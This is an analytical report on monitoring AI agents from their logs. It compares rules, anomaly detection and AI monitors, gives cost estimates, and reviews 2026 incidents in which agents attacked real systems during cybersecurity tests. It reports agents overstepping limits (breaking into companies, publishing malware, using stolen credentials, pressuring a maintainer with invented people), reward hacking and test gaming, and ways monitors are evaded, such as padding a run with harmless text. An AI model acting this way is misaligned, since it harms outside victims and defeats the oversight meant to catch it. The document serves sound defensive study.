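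Rules miss whatever the people who wrote them did not foresee. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used rules of both kinds to choose which actions an AI auditor would read, then looked at the harmful runs that went undetected. The rules had skipped an upgrade to a software package, a call to a Python function outside their keyword list, and two browser clicks that the log identified only by number. The billing company's rule would fail in the same way if someone had pasted the password into a file called "deployment notes".

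An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a person or program and flags departures from it. If this developer's agents have edited billing code for six months and never touched the production database, call 4 stands out even though nobody wrote a rule about it. The same request from a database administrator's agent would look normal, even if a thief were using the administrator's key. A new employee has no history, so almost anything their agents do looks unusual.

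An AI reader can compare the developer's request with what the agent did. It can flag call 4 and explain in the alert that nobody asked for a test on live data. It also has the best chance of catching the other version of the run, in which the agent weakens the test until it cannot fail. Agents routinely edit test files, so that edit would not look unusual or match a sensible rule, but a capable model could detect that the new test no longer checks anything.

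| Method | Credentials-file run | Weakened test | Common false alerts | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | Caught if the file or command matches a pattern | Missed | Agents that use credentials legitimately | Writing and updating rules |
| Departure from normal | Caught if this developer's agents normally avoid production | Probably missed | New staff, new tools, unusual projects | Staff time to work out what each alert means |
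| AI reader | Probably caught | Possibly caught, if the reader sees the edit | Work that someone approved outside the log | Tokens |

### Why anomaly detection did poorly in real networks

Anomaly detection seems well suited to finding unanticipated misconduct, and computer scientists spent many years applying it to network traffic. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organizations used the machine-learning versions when machine learning was succeeding at tasks such as product recommendation and spam filtering. They gave several reasons, some more applicable to agent logs than others.

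Machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from huge numbers of both spam and legitimate messages, while an anomaly detector sees mostly normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This is still a problem for detectors that learn only from a company's own log, but less so for an AI model that reads the log, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text what theft, sabotage and carelessness look like and doesn't need examples from the company.

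Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that a shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, whereas each false alarm about an intrusion takes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Monitoring agent logs has the same problem, because bad agent runs are probably as rare as intrusions, or rarer, and the reviewers are just as busy.

Another problem is the semantic gap. A detector may correctly flag a machine's traffic as unusual without showing the analyst whether it is an attack or a new backup program. AI models that read the logs have narrowed this gap considerably because they can describe what the agent did and why it looks wrong, but a reviewer still has to check the explanation against the log.

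Network traffic is also so varied that "normal" is hard to define, especially over short periods. It may be even harder to define for agent logs, because when a company switches to a new model, all its agents may start to work differently at once. A detector trained on the old model's logs would then flag much of the new model's ordinary work.

The last problem was evaluation. Organizations do not want to publish their traffic, so researchers had few realistic public datasets, and the best known were about ten years old. Organizations do not want to publish their inference logs either. Researchers can now generate agent runs easily, but the misconduct in them is usually staged.

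### Comparing groups of runs

The newer *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) also looks for unusual behavior, but it does so by comparing groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. It flags actions that are much more common in one group than in the others, and a person then decides whether the difference matters.

An AI model first rewrites each tool call as two short lines, one on what the agent did and one on its likely purpose, leaving out the names of files and projects. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions get similar numbers, and software uses these to place every action on a flat map. For any point on the map, the tool then calculates:

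distinctiveness for group g = density of group g's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Areas with a high score appear in red, and the reviewer clicks on a few points there to read the original tool calls. The tool can also produce a ranked list that gives priority to distinctive actions but draws them from across the map to limit repetition.

Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw this way in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions that read the project's saved history, which still contained the missing code, and the model was copying it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

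In three trials, a reviewer reading the ranked list from the top would have found a confirmed case of misbehavior after about 1, 3 and 4 actions. A reviewer reading actions at random would have needed about 6, 29 and 91, which is 6 to 23 times as many.

An AI reader might have missed this kind of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar use of saved history in another coding test, it labeled the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick. Like fixed rules, an AI reader may therefore miss misconduct that nobody has described in advance.

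The million-run company could use this method to compare its agents before and after a change of model. If the new model often gets around a permission check, the tool would probably show a new cluster. It would be much less useful for catching a single hidden change to a safety test. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in very few runs may not form a cluster, and that the comparison loses power when every group misbehaves equally. In their hardest trial, misbehavior made up 1.1% of the target group's actions, while one in 50,000 of the company's runs is bad.

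At a false positive rate of 5%, adding six examples found with the tool to an AI monitor's instructions raised GPT-4.1's recall from 36% to 44% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 86% to 58%. GPT-5.4-mini perhaps concentrated on the examples and neglected other kinds of cheating. A company that adds the lessons of each incident to its monitor's instructions should therefore retest the monitor each time.

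### Anthropic's pipeline, from flag to reader

The most detailed public account of an AI monitor at work is Anthropic's risk assessment of April 2026. The pipeline has several stages:

1. Two monitors, one reading replies alone and the other prompts and replies, flag suspicious exchanges.
2. A filter discards common kinds of false alert. It removes 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-reply monitor.
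3. A summarizing tool condenses what is left, in layers, and picks out the actions that look most worrying. For the prompt-and-reply monitor, this produces about 30 summaries a week.
4. Researchers read about 50 runs a week and escalate some of them.

Both monitors were versions of Claude Opus 4.6. By August Anthropic had moved the prompt-and-reply monitor to Claude Opus 4.8, according to ai.rud.is.

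The reply-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read, and the prompt-and-reply monitor flagged 1%. If the million-run company used the second monitor on all 20 million of its monthly calls, it would get 200,000 flags, and the filter would leave 10,000. Reviewers working at Anthropic's pace would read a little over 200 runs a month. Many of the flags would come from the same runs, but even if each flagged run had ten of them, there would be 1,000 runs, and the summarizing tool would have to discard about four in five.

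The later stages determine most of what people see, but Anthropic has tested them much less than the monitors. Its test with five planted runs covered only the stages after the prompt-and-reply monitor, and Anthropic ran no similar test for the reply-only monitor.

### How many bad runs do the monitors flag?

Anthropic tested two versions of the prompt-and-reply monitor. The earlier one gave its verdict immediately, and the later one wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows the share of bad cases each version flagged.

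| Test set | Immediate verdict | Reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real internal runs with reckless or insecure actions | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Attacks staged by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Invented runs with dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, where an agent attempts a hidden side task, without extended thinking | 89% | 94% |
| The same, with extended thinking | 94% | 97% |
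| 69 runs in which Mythos Preview completed a side task in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |

Having the monitor reason before answering helped on most of these sets, with the clearest gain on the 69 side tasks. It also raised the share of ordinary traffic flagged from 0.3% to 1%, so the later stages had about three times as many flags to sort.

The first row is closest to what most companies would face, and it is the newer version's weakest result. It caught five of seven runs (71%), but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. Anthropic often learned of these runs by some other route, which makes them a fairer test of what the monitor misses than if the monitor had found them all itself.

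The reply-only monitor flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had selected for stealthiness. After researchers removed the agent's direct discussion of its side goal, the monitor flagged 97%, so it did not depend solely on that discussion. It flagged only 72% of invented examples that consisted of a single reply. It also sometimes failed to flag cases where the model considered a bad action and then rejected it, even when Anthropic wanted them flagged.

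Monitoring has also caught a problem that testing before release missed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to insert bugs into code only after working across several sessions that shared a memory file. The company's alignment audit, in which investigators question and test a model, did not detect this behavior, but the monitoring system did.

Anthropic's best guess is that the monitors flag a high share of bad runs for most of the risks a coding agent poses. The main exception is strategic sandbagging. This estimate seems reasonable for the kinds of attack Anthropic tested, although a METR staff member found one strategy that almost always got past the prompt-and-reply monitor.

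### When the harmful step is buried in harmless text

Agents can work for hours, so a harmful step may sit in the middle of a very long record. Anthropic tested how a monitor handles long records by adding harmless text to bad runs. In the longest version, the monitor had to read at least 400,000 tokens, or roughly 300,000 words.

| Test set | Harmless text added | Immediate verdict | Reasons first |
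| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 difficult cases | None | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |
| Anthropic's internal test set | 200,000 tokens before | 81% | 87% |
| Anthropic's internal test set | 400,000 tokens before | 77% | 87% |

The internal set combines the real, staged and invented runs from the first three rows of the earlier table. Its bad runs seem obvious enough that the newer monitor found most of them even when 400,000 harmless tokens came before them. Harmless text hid the difficult cases much more easily, especially when it came both before and after the harmful step.

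Anthropic considers that last condition less like its own system, because its monitor examines a run many times as it grows. If the monitor reads the exchange in which the agent takes the harmful step, that step is at the end of the text. But Anthropic samples 25% of such exchanges from common coding agents. For the other 75%, the monitor can find the harmful step only in later prompts that repeat it, each with more text after it than the last.

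Prompt length hardly matters in a short run such as the billing run, whose longest prompt has 8,300 tokens. In a run that lasts all day, though, the monitor may read a later, longer prompt that contains the evidence and miss it. The chance that a sample includes the evidence is therefore an upper limit on the chance of catching the run.

### Two deletions that nobody saw

The April assessment reports two occasions when Mythos Preview accidentally deleted cluster jobs in bulk. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline.

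Anthropic thinks the pipeline's later stages probably did not flag the accidental deletions because those stages emphasize "high risk pathways". The assessment lists six: doing safety research badly on purpose, undermining particular safety projects, planting backdoors in code, poisoning training data, escaping from the company's control, and setting up an unauthorized copy of a model inside the company. Accidental deletions fit none of these. Anthropic says it would still have liked the pipeline to surface them, because they clearly went against what the user wanted.

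The emphasis made sense for the researchers, who study AI systems that might deliberately work against people. They have 50 runs to read each week, so they have good reason to put a possible backdoor ahead of a clumsy cleanup. But the people whose computing jobs were lost on the cluster would have ranked the cases differently. So would most companies, because their agents are more likely to delete the wrong data than to sabotage research.

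The monitor flagged both of these incidents, but the pipeline as a whole caught neither, so a better monitor would not have helped. A company could instead give each kind of harm its own queue. Flags about destructive commands could go to the owner of the affected system, who may be able to tell within a minute whether the deletion was intended. A simple rule could do part of this without AI, for example by alerting the cluster's owner whenever one account deletes more than 100 jobs in an hour.

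The pipeline worked for the cases it favored, finding several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

### OpenAI's results and what they leave out

OpenAI has published figures for the monitor that reads its internal coding agents' runs. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

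A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. If the total was 30 million runs, the rate is one alert per 30,000 runs. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 1%, which counts single exchanges before any filtering. Few alerts could mean that there are few problems or that the monitor misses many.

OpenAI's evidence on that point is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. The developer in the billing example would have had nothing to report because the agent's final message did not mention the production database.

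GovAI, a research organization, also objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. That is largely right, though the five planted runs are a small exception. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of staged attacks that reach human review, and the two deletions show why that figure matters. It also wants them to publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of use. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring.

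### Using rules to choose what the AI reads

Reading every action with a capable model is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used rules to select which actions to examine. Their AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then read each selected action along with the task and the agent's recent steps, and labeled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They flagged a run if it received one malicious label or three suspicious ones.

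The rules started out crude and covered any action that changed something or sent information out. Over five rounds, another copy of the same model studied the system's mistakes and proposed changes to the rules and the auditor's instructions. The system kept a change only if it improved this score:

score = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ starting token cost)

Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful:

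| Setup | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Actions read per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules select, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules select, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than having the AI auditor read everything, but it caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. It missed ten runs that the full reading caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action, and in the other five, the auditor read the action but judged it too leniently.

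The apparent improvement in false alerts is less certain. The tuned system flagged four of 68 harmless runs (5.9%), down from eight, but it flagged eight of 33 (24%) in a separate set. Even a 5.9% rate would give the company with a million runs a month about 59,000 false alerts a month, so the system would still need several more stages before its alerts reached people.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, Anthropic's safety guardrails sometimes blocked the auditor from processing a run, mostly when the run was malicious. The researchers counted every blocked run as flagged. A company that treated these blocks as technical errors and skipped the runs could miss some of its worst cases.

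Anthropic used a similar design on a far larger scale after it found that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the real internet. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the four known incidents again. The rule worked well because the investigators knew what they were looking for, and a transcript with no sign of internet access was unlikely to contain such an incident. No single pattern would narrow a search for all kinds of misbehavior in the same way.

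### Asking the AI narrower questions

The provenance check by She and colleagues, which looks for evidence supporting each proposed action, misses far fewer misaligned runs than a direct question does. Part of this improvement comes from the way the question is asked.

The check covers the tool, the details and the interpretation of the request in separate stages. In the last stage, the model judges from the request, the tool's documentation and the earlier steps whether there was more than one reasonable next step. It doesn't see what the agent proposed to do, which makes it harder to invent a justification for the agent's choice.

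The provenance check takes an average of 3.6 model calls per case and about three times as many input tokens as a direct question. At July 2026 prices, it cost an average of 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for a direct question. But it also makes it possible to use smaller models. GPT-5-mini with the provenance check missed 1.2% of misaligned runs on one benchmark and 2.9% on the other. GPT-5 with a direct question missed 27.3% and 2.3%, and cost more.

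The check still produces far too many false alerts to send to a security team. It flagged 13% of runs that had completed their tasks correctly, compared with 31% for the direct question. On a small set of 34 runs that human annotators had judged fully aligned, it flagged 14.5%, slightly more than the direct question's 10.9%. These rates may be acceptable if the question goes to the person who gave the task. The billing developer, for example, could answer "Did you mean the production database?" in a few seconds.

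The method also has gaps that matter for the billing agent. It examines only actions that change something, so it would ignore the opening of the credentials file and wait for call 4. It does not judge text or code that the agent writes, because new text has no source to trace, so it would miss the weakened test. The benchmark runs averaged only about two steps, so they do not show how the method would perform after an agent has worked for several hours.

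### What it costs to read everything

Claude Opus 4.8 launched in May 2026 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Suppose the million-run company uses it as a monitor. The company's 20 million calls a month average 12,000 tokens each, the same as Cloudflare's, for a total of 240 billion tokens. Suppose each reply has 500 tokens, the last call in a run has about 20,000, and each of the monitor's verdicts takes 200, a little less than in Zhang and colleagues' test.

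| What the monitor reads | Cost of reading | Cost of verdicts | Total a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every prompt and reply | $1,200,000 | $100,000 | $1,300,000 |
| A random 25% of calls | $300,000 | $25,000 | $325,000 |
| Every reply, without its prompt | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| The last call of every run | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| A random 0.2% of calls | $2,400 | $200 | $2,600 |

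Having a monitor read all the logs would cost about as much as running the agents, if both use models with the same prices. Providers often charge less for repeated text and for jobs that can wait, so the actual bill could be well under half of that. If rules saved as many tokens as they did for Zhang and colleagues, the cost in the first row would fall to about $400,000.

A monitor can cover a whole run for about 10 cents by reading only the last call, because that call's prompt normally repeats everything that happened before. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour costs about $8. Reading the last call is also cheaper and more complete than reading the 25% sample. In a run of 20 calls where the agent misbehaves in call 10, the sample costs three times as much and has a 96% chance of including the evidence.

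Monitoring a sample of calls can raise an alert sooner, while the agent is still working. Reading only the last call also fails when the software has shortened the history, and it is the method most affected by the long-text problem. These weaknesses are probably acceptable for a company whose runs end at 20,000 tokens, but a company whose agents work all day would do better to read each run in sections, perhaps every 50,000 tokens. Each section should include the original request to show what the agent was supposed to do.

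## How were known cases of agent misbehaviour discovered?

Researchers test monitors mostly on staged attacks and selected runs, which can't show how organizations discover unexpected misbehavior. Several organizations have published accounts of real cases, most of which involved agents breaking into outside systems, or trying to, during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The organizations had nearly always logged what their agents did, but none reported that a monitor reading the log discovered the misbehavior.

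| Case | What the agent did | Records that existed | Who or what noticed first | Time to discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, reported December 2025 | Probed an internal network and mined cryptocurrency | Firewall alerts, training records | The firewall | Not published |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | Stored runs | Staff collecting runs for an outside review | About seven months |
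| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company, copied user data and deleted an account | Stored runs | Staff searching stored runs | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used stolen credentials | Stored runs | A public registry removed the software; a search of stored runs identified the agent | Under an hour for the software; up to about three months for the agent |
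| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stored runs | Staff searching stored runs | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, computing cluster | Deleted many jobs | No inference log | Anthropic, from the damage | Not published |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private code | Stored runs, server and security logs | Hugging Face's security monitoring | Five days at most for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
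| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Tried to get malicious code into a public project | Stored runs, network records | A network alert | About three days |

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. The prompts also did not list which systems were off limits.

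The case with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one, and in four runs the model found the real company and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the real company. It then downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. In its reasoning, the model called them real users, but it assumed the company had agreed to take part.

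Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet it saw was simulated.

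An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later, after concluding that the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

Anthropic did not know about its three incidents when OpenAI disclosed one of its own on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found all three, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organizations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

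The evidence sat in storage for up to three months, and finding it took about a day. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, but the investigators knew to look for signs of internet access. Anthropic's usual practice, an automated review of a sample of runs afterwards, was much less likely to find them. Anthropic hasn't published the size of that sample. If it was 5% of runs, there was a 26% chance that it included at least one of the six, and the reviewing software would still have had to recognize the problem.

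### What the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had overlooked. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the task going. The model tried to quit seven more times. In the meantime, it got into an outsider's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

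Nobody had thought to write a rule that flags an agent trying and failing to quit. This simple rule could have caught the run before the attack began, since that behaviour is unusual and easy to detect.

In August, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones. On September 2, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident soon afterward. Its wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. This is reassuring, though a search that finds all four known incidents could still miss more than half of such incidents.

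The quick search also led Anthropic to a wrong explanation. In July, it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had edited the stored record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, then rerun the model from that point. The model still attacked in most cases, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A stored run can quickly show what an agent did, but finding out why can take weeks of experiments.

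### Would the monitors have caught these runs?

Casar also argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. Anthropic has since run two of its existing monitors on the first three incidents: the offline monitor it uses on internal agents, and auto mode, a feature of its coding agent that checks actions before they happen and blocks dangerous ones.

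| Run | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Would have blocked 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The monitor did catch the incident involving the internal research model, but only because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged nothing.

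An organization that has the full reasoning could have its monitor read each risky run twice, once with the reasoning and once without. Customers of the largest US providers don't get the full reasoning, so their monitors can only read runs without it. This evidence suggests that its absence would help a monitor assess a run like Mythos 5's but make it harder to assess one like the research model's.

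These results support part of Anthropic's case against Casar. Its monitor could have detected at least two of the three incidents, but it wasn't checking the runs. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a quick alert could have given staff time to intervene.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking online for the answers to an evaluation they were taking. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

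Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, that it had itself detected an attack by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company uses language models to sort through its security data, and combining several signals raised the alarm. Its investigators then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. These were Hugging Face's own security records, and it had no access to the attacker's inference log.

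According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity in the company's research systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

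OpenAI had seen warnings much earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a server meant for software packages, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
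- On July 5, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The June alert was correct, and the people who investigated it identified the right evaluation but misjudged how serious the problem was. A better detector would not have prevented that misjudgment, as was also the case at Target in 2013.

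OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert in July might also have received the same response as the one in June.

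OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert, which may matter more. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought the evidence was strong enough to stop it. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Outsiders have done little to examine the missed warnings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review also left out OpenAI's own investigation process, so the account of what staff saw in May and June comes only from OpenAI.

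### Network alerts at two other organizations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered its case through ordinary network security. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge with internet access, which AISI had deliberately allowed. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

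In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. This began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's record within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

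AISI knew where to look because of the network alert, and it learned what had happened from the agent's record. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the behavior late and that a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on an agent model called ROME, describes a similar order of events. The company's firewall raised severe alerts about traffic from its training servers, and the team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. The alerts continued, so the researchers compared the alert times with the training records. The traffic coincided with runs in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The agent had been probing the internal network and using Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks required.

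### What these cases can and can't establish

Of the eight cases in the table, four were discovered when staff reviewed stored runs, three through security monitoring, and one through the damage it caused. The discoveries weren't independent. Hugging Face's alarm contributed to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's search, so one victim's security system helped expose five of the eight cases.

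Network monitoring probably did well because of where the agents were working. A sandbox or training server should have few outside connections, so an unexpected one is strong evidence of a problem. The same connection from a developer's laptop would be hard to notice among the thousands made that day. Network monitoring also can't detect misconduct that produces no suspicious traffic, such as the billing agent's weakening of a test until it can't fail.

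This table is weak evidence against inference-log monitors, because most of the runs took place in tests or training, which the monitors either didn't cover or only sampled. Anthropic's monitor of internal coding agents found dangerous actions that nobody had otherwise noticed, though two bulk deletions it flagged never reached a human reader. When a monitor catches an agent early and someone stops it, there may be no incident to report, so the table may leave out some of the monitors' successes.

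A larger bias works in the other direction, because cases that nobody noticed are missing. Those cases probably had no outside victim, crash or odd network traffic. The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average. Most of the accounts also come from AI developers and a government testing institute. Ordinary companies rarely publish anything comparable and are less likely to have the staff to search 141,006 runs.

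### When late discovery still helps

A search three months after a break-in can still limit the consequences if the harm is reversible. A stolen password remains dangerous until its owner changes it, so Anthropic's late warnings were useful to the companies it reached. A company can restore a deleted table if it has a backup. The $40 refund that the billing agent might have created by accident would be easy to correct months later.

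Training can be reversible too. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work. According to Anthropic, the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. If the company had noticed a month later, it would have had to discard a month of training.

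Other harm is permanent as soon as it happens. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users, and deleting Anthropic's copy may leave other copies. Fifteen systems had already run the Mythos 5 package when PyPI removed it. As with the PocketOS deletion, discovery can help the victims respond, but only a check before the action can prevent the loss.

Reversible harm can also be undone only for a limited time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and reviews its logs every quarter, it will find many deletions too late to undo them. It would do better to review its logs often enough to meet the shortest deadline that matters.

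Even when the harm is permanent, a late discovery can help prevent the next incident. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run from several points with different evidence added. When nothing was added, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. The rate was almost the same, at 67%, with a registration record showing that the company was a real, years-old business. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

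Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. Any company can do the same for its own agents. Anthropic could do the experiment only because it had kept the full text of the run.

### Blocking an action before it happens

In August 2026, Anthropic added real-time blocking to its cybersecurity evaluations. When an agent requests a tool call, a classifier checks whether the agent is aggressively probing the test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the software refuses the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic tested these monitors on the summer's incidents and found that they caught the behavior reliably.

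Anthropic uses a modified version of the classifier in training. A model that gets a lower reward each time the classifier stops it might learn to evade the classifier instead of giving up the bad behavior, and the modification is meant to reduce that incentive.

Anthropic has not published how often either version stops harmless work, but its older classifiers show how large the problem can be. These filters, which stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three of the main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong. They react to the instructions for the exercise itself and would also block legitimate tests, so Anthropic leaves them off during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic describes the general trade-off as a safety margin, where a wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

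Hugging Face ran into this problem during its own breach. Its investigators first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. They then switched to GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

The disruption also depends on what happens after a block. Auto mode refuses a single action, gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user. In Anthropic's published tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

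Suppose the company with a million runs a month used a blocker with that error rate, and each run contained 19 tool calls. If the errors were independent, about 7% of harmless runs would have at least one wrongly blocked call. If each block ended the run, as in Anthropic's evaluations, the company would lose more than 70,000 harmless runs a month. If the agent could continue another way, most of those runs would be delayed only slightly.

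Not blocking any actions can also disrupt work. When Anthropic discovered the incidents, it had no way to stop only the dangerous actions, so it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

A company can compare these costs for each kind of action. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, or:

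p > c / (c + H)

If wrongly blocking an action wastes $5 of a developer's time and deleting the production database would cost $50,000, the company should block any deletion of that database with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. For a test database that costs $20 to rebuild, the threshold is 20%. A single threshold for all actions would be far too lax for the production database or far too strict for the test database. A company can require approval for the few commands that destroy production data or send it outside the company, and let agents make easily undone changes without approval, provided someone reads the log before the backups expire.

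## Can logs expose people who misuse the organization's AI?

Blocking software can stop an agent from deleting a production database, whether or not a person told it to. It is less useful against people who misuse AI, because many of their requests are for things the company allows. To catch them, someone has to notice that an ordinary request comes from the wrong person or serves the wrong purpose.

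### Rule-breakers, thieves and strangers

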